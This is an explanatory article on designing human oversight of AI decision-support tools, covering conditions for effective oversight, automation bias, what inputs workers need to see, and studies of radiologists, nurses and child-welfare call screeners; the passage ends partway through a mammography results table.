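# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decision support: the data access and decision authority workers need

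## What it takes for a person to oversee a decision system

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect, rather than only watching the system or auditing it later. Hospitals use such arrangements for alerts and image-reading tools, insurers for claims, and employers for hiring, scheduling and discipline. The software, called a decision support system, gives the person a score, alert, ranking or recommendation for a decision she is supposed to make. Whether she actually oversees the system depends on practical conditions, such as what her screen shows, how long she has to decide, and what happens to her if she disagrees.

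### One decision from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a man with an aching jaw calls a nurse on a telephone advice line. The decision about him has seven steps, and people can take part in most of them.

1. Data collection. The nurse types in the man's age, his symptoms and how long he has had them. She can correct an entry, but she cannot add a field that the designers left out.
2. Computation. The software turns the entries into an urgency score. Nobody can step in while it runs. People had their say earlier, when they picked the training data and the threshold for an alert.
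3. Display. A score appears on the screen, or an alert, or nothing at all. Designers and managers choose which, and at what moment in the call.
4. Judgement. The nurse weighs the output against what she hears, for instance that the man is short of breath between sentences.
5. Action. She sends an ambulance or books an appointment for tomorrow. Until she does, she can still change the outcome.
6. Recording. The system stores the score, her choice and any reason she typed. A supervisor can look for patterns later.
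7. Contest. The man or his family complains, and someone looks at the case again. This is human review: a person re-examines a decision after it was made, usually at the request of the one affected.

In this story the nurse is an advised worker, someone who receives a system's output and decides about someone or something else. Suppose the advice line also runs software that times her calls, rates her tone of voice and counts how often she overrides the urgency score by departing from it. For that software she is a monitored worker, because her own conduct is the input. The same seven steps apply to this second system, but the team manager is now the advised worker and the nurse takes the caller's place. She supplies data by working, and she can contest the result if she ever learns of it. The second system can also affect how she uses the first. Because overriding a score takes longer than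 accepting it and her calls are timed, she may stop overriding, and a designer who studies only the alert screen will not find out why.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. The best-known figures on its spread come from a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for its report *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to an OECD brief on the same survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

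These numbers are high partly because the survey defined adoption broadly. It asked about 15 kinds of tool, and a firm counts as an adopter if it uses any one of them, even if that is only software that allocates shifts. The tools need not involve AI. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% had tools that sanction poor performance. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compares the OECD's figures with a Eurobarometer average of 51.3% and an estimate of 14.5% of firms from a 2024 European survey of enterprises. It advises caution with all of these surveys because their questions and respondents differed.

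The managers who answered the OECD's survey are themselves workers who get advice from these tools. About 60% thought the tools improved their decisions. But 28% of users cited unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27% cited difficulty following the logic of the tools' decisions.

### Deciding, approving, supervising, reviewing

Organisations use the term "human oversight" for jobs that have little in common. The nurse on the telephone decides with advice. Nothing happens to the caller until she acts, and the score is one of several things she considers. A claims reviewer who opens a file containing a ready-made denial approves an output. She too must act before anything happens, but she only has to agree. A person who supervises many outputs watches a stream of them, or a dashboard of totals, and steps in when something looks wrong. If she does nothing, everything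 goes through. An appeals officer reviews decisions afterwards, when the patient has already gone without the treatment or the courier without the work.

A job can change from one kind to another while its description stays the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one case in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence that they deferred to it, since a good officer would often agree with an accurate score anyway. But if an officer accepts a score because it came from the system, the decision is effectively automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation"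 for this. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

Supervising many outputs also differs from the work that experts trained for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had psychologists and computer scientists oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time limit must have contributed a good deal to this, but employers set such limits too. Participants were happier when they could concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers where they knew the AI was weak.

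### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Philosophers commonly require the first three before holding anyone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

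Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the decision situation. She has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did. A claims reviewer might have the right to reverse any denial, a quiet office and the desire to get the file right. But if her screen shows the recommendation and a billing code without the doctor's notes, she cannot tell a good denial from a bad one.

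Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a ward nurse sees that a patient's fall-risk score is based on another patient's records. She ticks "disagree", but the score still goes into the care plan because the hospital never connected the tick box to anything. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that does not work. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line. The distinction matters for workers because most overrides are possible but unattractive.

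A person overseeing a decision system needs self-control, meaning the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability. A radiologist at the end of a double shift may have the images, the authority and good intentions, and still look at a bleed without registering it. Boredom can have the same effect. One example in the literature is a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused on it.

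Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone else's interests. The clearest failure is malice, as when a racist overseer of university admissions marks down the applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. Role conflict is probably more common. A personnel manager might have to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. If correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone.

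Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are less concerned about double roles. They treat it as normal for a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes to be both user and overseer. The two views are compatible because correcting a wrong scan reading serves the radiologist's main job as well as her oversight of the tool, whereas the personnel manager's correction counts against her in her main job.

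The listed conditions may not be as separate as they look. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to the crash, as one would expect, but also less knowledgeable. Although the finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt rather than what they knew, it suggests that an employer who takes away overseers' power to act may also make them less attentive.

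Sterz and colleagues sort sixteen workplace and design factors by the conditions they help or harm. Time pressure harms both epistemic access and causal power. Training is the only factor they expect to help with all four conditions. Accountability can help or harm. A duty to explain oneself can make people more careful, but if only an override requires a written report, people will override less, even when they should. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is based on reasoning rather than measurement. They also apply their conditions to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output. They point out that the article requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input.

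*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 healthcare paper, gives a similar list but leaves out intentions. It says a clinician's presence is not enough without epistemic capacity, cognitive space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene.

### Being able to act, and the act being feasible

Causal power is the condition that most needs explaining, and Gaube and colleagues explain part of it. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they name two preconditions for intervening successfully.

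"Oversight capability" concerns the person. The overseer needs the authority, system permissions and skill to intervene, a correct picture of the situation, the willingness to act, and knowledge of which colleague is supposed to act. "Intervention feasibility" concerns the act itself. It depends on how often the overseer would have to intervene, how much time and effort each intervention takes, its expense and any damage to reputation, how urgent the case is, and what the organization's rules allow. A nurse who may override any alert but must spend ten minutes on forms each time has oversight capability, but overriding alerts is not feasible on a busy night.

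The EDPS describes a case from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a job seeker's category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

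Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it retrained, and compliance overseers enforce law and contracts. Their hiring example shows why one layer is not enough. A system scores video interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and their scores can drop as a result. The hiring manager can notice bad audio in one video and ignore that score, but she needs a technician with the aggregate figures to see that a whole group is scoring low. The technician is also allowed to switch the scoring off. The example is a worked exercise, not a study of a real employer, but the way it divides access to data and authority to act is realistic. When Gaube and colleagues filled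 in their template for hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the usual academic definition, in which the automated cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error, and medical students in the paper's experiment made both. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor withholds a safe medicine because a false alert warns of a drug interaction. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system doesn't flag it. For example, no alert appears, and the doctor prescribes something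 dangerous that she might have caught if she had checked for herself.

Omission errors are harder to design against because the screen shows nothing for a worker to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the attitude behind these errors, in which clinicians take a missing alert or a low score as reassurance.

Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. This bias therefore grows with the quality of the system, and not all of it can be blamed on laziness. Access to information doesn't eliminate it either. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it.

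### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS briefing lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it describes as flawed, and illustrates each with a case. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about the people.

| Assumption | Case that the EDPS sets against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016; the crash was fatal |
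| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker in the UK missed signs of heart attack |
| Automation leaves human judgement untouched | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| With a person supervising, the decision is not automated | Durham's officers frequently followed the reoffending tool |
| The operator has the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
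| A person and a machine together do better | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system; two planes crashed |
| The operator has the means to override | Polish employment advisers had the authority, but too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines for using it |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
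| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM's cancer treatment adviser |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian staff passed automated welfare debt notices without proper review |

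Some cases don't fit neatly under their entries in the list. Babylon's tool advised patients directly, so its case is more an example of software failing without an overseer than of a missing handover to one. The exam advisers were outside the process and did not operate it. The list is best used to identify ways oversight goes wrong, not to estimate how often it does.

In the EDPS's view, staff in Australia's Robodebt case had both the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but failed to do so because their intentions did not fit the role. Yet it also reports that management set targets for the number of notices and put throughput ahead of accuracy, so the staff's intentions were largely their employer's. The briefing describes a similar result from an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants tended to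 put the company's interests before fairness, whether or not the company had spelled out those interests.

The EDPS restates the four conditions for human oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control, which an overseer can lose through fatigue or boredom, with agency. It holds that operators have agency only if they can override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. It observes that some hold back from overriding because the system might turn out to have been right.

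## The data an advised worker needs to judge a recommendation

An advised worker can improve on a system's output in two ways. She may have private information, meaning information relevant to the case that the system lacks, such as the sound of a caller's breathing. Or she may notice that an input is wrong, outdated or missing, as when a risk score uses a blood test from before the patient's operation. Without either, she has little reason to depart from the output.

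### What an observation is worth

Suppose a hospital starts preventive treatment when a patient's risk of a complication reaches 25%. Its system gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, and 20 of them go on to have the complication. The score is accurate for the group, but staff who follow it treat none of the 100 patients and miss all 20 cases.

A nurse now looks at the 100 patients and sees that 40 have become confused since yesterday, which the system has no field to record. The risk is 40% among these patients, or 16 cases, and about 7% among the other 60, or 4 cases. If the nurse acts on what she saw, the hospital treats 40 patients and catches 16 of the 20 cases.

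Treating the 40 confused patients also means treating 24 people who don't need it. Starting treatment at 25% makes sense if missing a case is three times as bad as treating someone needlessly, because at that risk three patients don't need the treatment for every one who does. If each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and each missed case as three, treating these 40 patients prevents 48 units and causes 24. Treating all 100 would prevent 60 and cause 80, so just being more willing to treat would have made things worse.

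An observation has this value only if it moves some patients across the threshold. If it had split the patients into 50 at 22% and 50 at 18%, the nurse would have known more, but the hospital would still have treated none of them.

Before adjusting a score for an observation, a worker must also check that the score doesn't already include it. In the example, 80% of the patients with the complication are confused, against 30% of the rest, so confusion multiplies the odds of a complication by about 2.7. If the system had used confusion, the confused patients' scores would have been 40%, and a nurse who adjusted for it again would have arrived at 64%. To avoid counting it twice, she has to know which facts went into the score.

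### What the screen has to show

To catch a bad input, the worker needs to see each input value, its source and when someone recorded it. The time matters for anything that changes, such as a pulse or a job applicant's address. The source matters because how staff obtain a measurement can affect how well the software works with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a test of a model that classified thyroid cell samples. On the same 100 slides, the model reached an AUC of 0.978 with scanner images and 0.895 with smartphone images. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Training the model on varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. Li and Wang also note that in live ultrasound the operator selects the images the AI receives, so a doctor who reads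 the result later would need to know which images those were.

Some inputs look like measurements but are somebody's judgement. The onset time of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one example. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at three hospitals in which people reviewing the same charts agreed on the onset time in only 36% of cases. If a screen gives the onset as 14:10, it should also name whoever decided that.

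Missing inputs need to be labeled as missing. If software fills a gap with a zero or an average, the worker cannot tell a patient with no earlier admissions from a patient whose history failed to load.

The screen should also list what the system never receives, for example the nurse's free-text notes or anything said on the call. The list tells a worker which of her observations the system lacks, and it can change when the software changes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sepsis system in Singapore that reads clinical notes as well as structured records. A nurse who has typed "newly confused" into the notes has already given that system her observation, so she should not count it again when judging the recommendation.

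She also needs the system's error record on similar cases, because an overall accuracy figure may hide a type of patient on whom it does badly. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a sepsis model, for example, can give some groups of patients more false alerts than others. The record should be recent and local, because they also explain that models get worse when documentation habits, equipment or the mix of patients change. They cite a review of 21 studies in intensive care for heart patients, in which about three quarters lacked validation on outside data. Error records can also count a correct alert as false, because successful treatment prevents the predicted event.

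Finally, the worker needs to know how uncertain the output is. A 20% risk expresses uncertainty about the patient, but the estimate itself may be well or poorly supported. If 200 of 1,000 similar patients had the complication, the true rate is probably between 18% and 23%, below the treatment threshold. If 4 of 20 did, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. In the second case, the nurse has good reason to examine the patient again before accepting that no treatment is needed.

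### A test for whether people add anything

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows why the software's greater accuracy does not settle whether to take people out of a decision, although managers sometimes argue that it does. Suppose an outcome depends on a recorded fact X and an unrecorded fact U. The software has only X but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both, but only as high or low, and she makes random mistakes. She can be less accurate than the software and still know something that no software limited to X could work out.

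Their test starts from the assumption that she knows nothing extra. Call her decision Ŷ and the outcome Y. The assumption, or null hypothesis, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The hypothesis is that once you know the system's inputs, her decision does not help you predict the outcome. The test is designed to refute this as follows.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
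3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the other one received. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions had no more errors than the real ones. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the expert used only the inputs X, swapping her decisions between two patients who look identical in X should not matter. If randomly shuffling decisions within such pairs nearly always adds errors, she was using information outside X to tell the patients apart.

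Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, rates such patients on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It omits whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. Alur and colleagues counted admission as correct for patients who needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days after being sent home.

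| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Each of these rules makes more correct decisions than the doctors, who admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% turned out to need it. Presumably the doctors preferred admitting someone unnecessarily to missing a bleed. But the test found strong evidence that they knew something the score leaves out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2 pairs (p < 0.001). Swapping changed nothing in the other 956 pairs because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

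The result holds only for a system limited to those nine facts. A system that also had the medication list might reduce the doctors' advantage. The method needs close matches, which are hard to find when a system has hundreds of inputs. It also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, though in medicine it often does. That problem is smaller here because a different specialist decided on the urgent procedure.

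*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change outcomes. It tests whether an adviser's actions predict how students later do, after accounting for administrative data. A positive result is a necessary but not sufficient condition for concluding that advisers target their help expertly.

A worker's private information can lie in how they read the data, not only in extra facts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares three radiologists with algorithms on chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The three saw only the image, with no patient history. They did not beat the algorithms on average, but for three of the five conditions, at least two of them did better than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. That advantage must have come from how they read the image.

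### Call screeners with faulty scores

The best field evidence on bad inputs comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

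The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values, so some scores on the screen were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the screeners had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

The screeners used the tool but did not simply follow it. They sent 71% of families with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more for investigation after the launch, up from 58% before it. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% otherwise. For families with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, they were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

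Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and the correction was clear only at the top of the scale. Of all reports that needed a supervisor's approval to close, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those that should not have been in this group.

Agreeing with the recalculated score does not make a decision right, because that score is also an estimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when a social worker visited the family. The screeners were picking out families who needed help. In the 11 to 15 band, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports that screeners passed on, compared with 15% of the others.

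The Allegheny screeners may never have noticed that the tool was faulty. A screener who hears a worrying call and looks up the family's history will ask for an investigation whatever score she sees. Workers can therefore correct for a fault without diagnosing it, but only if they can get the facts from a source other than the score. These screeners had the call itself and the administrative records, which still recorded families' histories correctly. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both things helped, but they could not separate the two with past data, and they leave open whether later recruits would do as well.

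The tool did not display its inputs. If it had, a screener might have spotted the zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that a tidy summary of the inputs might have led screeners to skip the original records. A sensible compromise is to link each displayed value to the record it came from.

### Radiologists with AI predictions, patient history, both or neither

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be pus, fluid or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* to explain why a radiologist might know better than an image-reading algorithm, which has no access to the patient's history.

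In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the clinical history added (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both added. Of these radiologists, 159 read different patients' X-rays in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

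The history brought the radiologists' probability estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' answer. The AI's predictions did not help on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They did harm when it gave a middling probability, or when the radiologist had been confident, without the AI, that the patient did not have the condition.

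The comparison may slightly overstate how much the history helped. The specialists had read the same notes, so part of the improvement could come from radiologists agreeing with people who had the same information.

To explain why good advice did not help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

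Someone who combines the AI's prediction with her own reading perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the prediction adds to her reading. The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own reading (b less than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. This is the nurse's mistake of counting confusion twice. Double counting can make advice harmful, whereas automation neglect alone would only make it less useful than it could be.

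These findings cast doubt on the list of things that a screen should show, because the radiologists already had several of them. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray. They had seen its performance on various conditions and 50 examples of its output, and they had to answer comprehension questions before they started. They also saw its uncertainty, expressed as a probability. Such information may be necessary, but people do not automatically use it well. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, it is usually better to leave a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, which calls for a deferral rule. An ideal combination of the two would have brought a modest gain, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.85 for the AI alone.

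Later work mostly supports the finding that people give AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in its experiment, where participants held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. This is compatible with automation bias, because a person can underuse good advice on average and still follow some bad advice.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists, measuring yes-or-no accuracy on 15 diagnostic tasks. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI, and less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their actual accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of improvement in that match. This suggests that workers might benefit from seeing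 their own error record beside the system's. But the result is a correlation, and it loses statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The drop may have come from radiologists learning when the tool is right or from their no longer checking.

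Follow-up scans offer some evidence about overrides in the other direction, where the radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and doctors don't rescan everyone. The error record that workers need is therefore hard to compile.

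### Do explanations reveal errors?

Many systems come with explanations, such as a list of the factors that contributed most to a score. Systems that analyse images often include a saliency map, which colours the areas that most affected the result. These explanations are meant to expose mistakes. If the map highlights the edge of an X-ray film instead of the lung, the radiologist should know to distrust the prediction.

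In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure with the help of an AI model, which was deliberately biased for some cases. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

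Other studies have found that explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and rates its risk of bias as low. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from the map was not statistically significant. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports on clinicians who estimated gestational age. The model's estimates reduced their errors, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose when explanations were added, perhaps only because they were doing the task for the third time.

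*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. The maps also made them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Post hoc explanations like these may not describe how the software actually reached its result, but the article argues that we rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often can't describe their own reasoning accurately either.

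Reviews of the wider literature are similarly mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. In one of those 11, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that this happens because an explanation frames the case in the system's terms, and a person under pressure then looks for evidence that fits that framing.

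The type of explanation doesn't account for the disagreement, since the neurosurgeons and Senoner's radiologists both had saliency maps. Part of the problem is that the trials measure average accuracy. If the AI is usually right, an explanation can raise average accuracy just by persuading people to agree with it more often, rather than by helping them catch its errors. Testing whether explanations reveal errors requires looking separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) does this and reports that wrong predictions substantially reduced clinicians' performance in every display format tested, including saliency maps. The paper notes that the AI may have been wrong on cases that were harder anyway.

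Another way to test whether workers use an explanation is to make it wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial in which doctors chose insulin doses with an AI's help. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the AI's reasons for the dose without telling the doctors. If doctors are just as happy with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not using the reasons to check the dose. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but a hospital could run the same test on any tool before buying it.

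Given this evidence, a designer with limited screen space should probably show input values before explanations. A nurse can check a recorded pulse against the patient in front of her, but an explanation comes from the same software as the recommendation, and she often has nothing to check it against.

### What US rules require

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the radiology tools above.

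The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption covered much of what a worker needs. It advised developers to describe the software's inputs, method and underlying data in plain language, and to point out missing or unusual values for the patient. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the criterion itself is in the statute, and only Congress can change it. The criterion applies to the product and its developer's intent, so a hospital can buy software that meets it without giving nurses time to review its recommendations.

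A separate federal rule, completed in December 2023 by the health department's office for health information technology, covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified record systems that supply predictive tools to let users see a list of facts about each tool, including its intended use, training data, test performance and how the developer checked it for fairness. A nurse can learn from the list what kinds of patients the tool was built for, but not that the blood test behind tonight's score is three days old, because the list is the same for every patient. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital that wants the list would be wise to require it in its vendor contract.

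## How the timing and form of advice affect judgement

How a worker interprets the data on her screen depends partly on when the AI's recommendation appears and what form it takes. Suppose a nurse on a telephone advice line sees the recommendation "low urgency" before a caller has finished describing his aching jaw. She starts from "low" and adjusts as he talks, but people tend to adjust too little from a starting point, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she had formed an opinion before the recommendation appeared, that opinion would have been the anchor, and she would probably have moved too little towards the recommendation.

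In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) observed both kinds of anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray agreed with the AI more often. Those who had to record an answer first rarely changed it when the AI's prediction differed.

The score may also narrow the nurse's search for evidence. After reading "low urgency", she may ask about the man's teeth but not whether he is short of breath. Studies of mammogram reading show something similar. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. When an AI system scored suspicious regions, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1% and spent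 a second longer on the lesion. They took about as long as they did without AI and were more accurate, with an AUC of 0.97 instead of 0.93.

A narrower search is efficient as long as the AI marks the right place. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but 39% when they read the same cases with the AI six weeks later. They made only slightly fewer eye fixations with the AI (0.44 a second instead of 0.47), so a narrower search is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

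Finally, people put less effort into checking a system that is usually right, which Sterz and colleagues consider rational. Suppose a check takes the nurse two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If one score in five is wrong, she finds an error for every 10 minutes of checking on average, but if one in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes 100 minutes, while other callers wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop a general rule about when to follow the system. People also defer more to an output that is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026).

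### The mammography experiment of 2023

Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In that study, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard system for classifying what a breast image shows, and it helps doctors decide what to do next.

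The researchers controlled the category suggested for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
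| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
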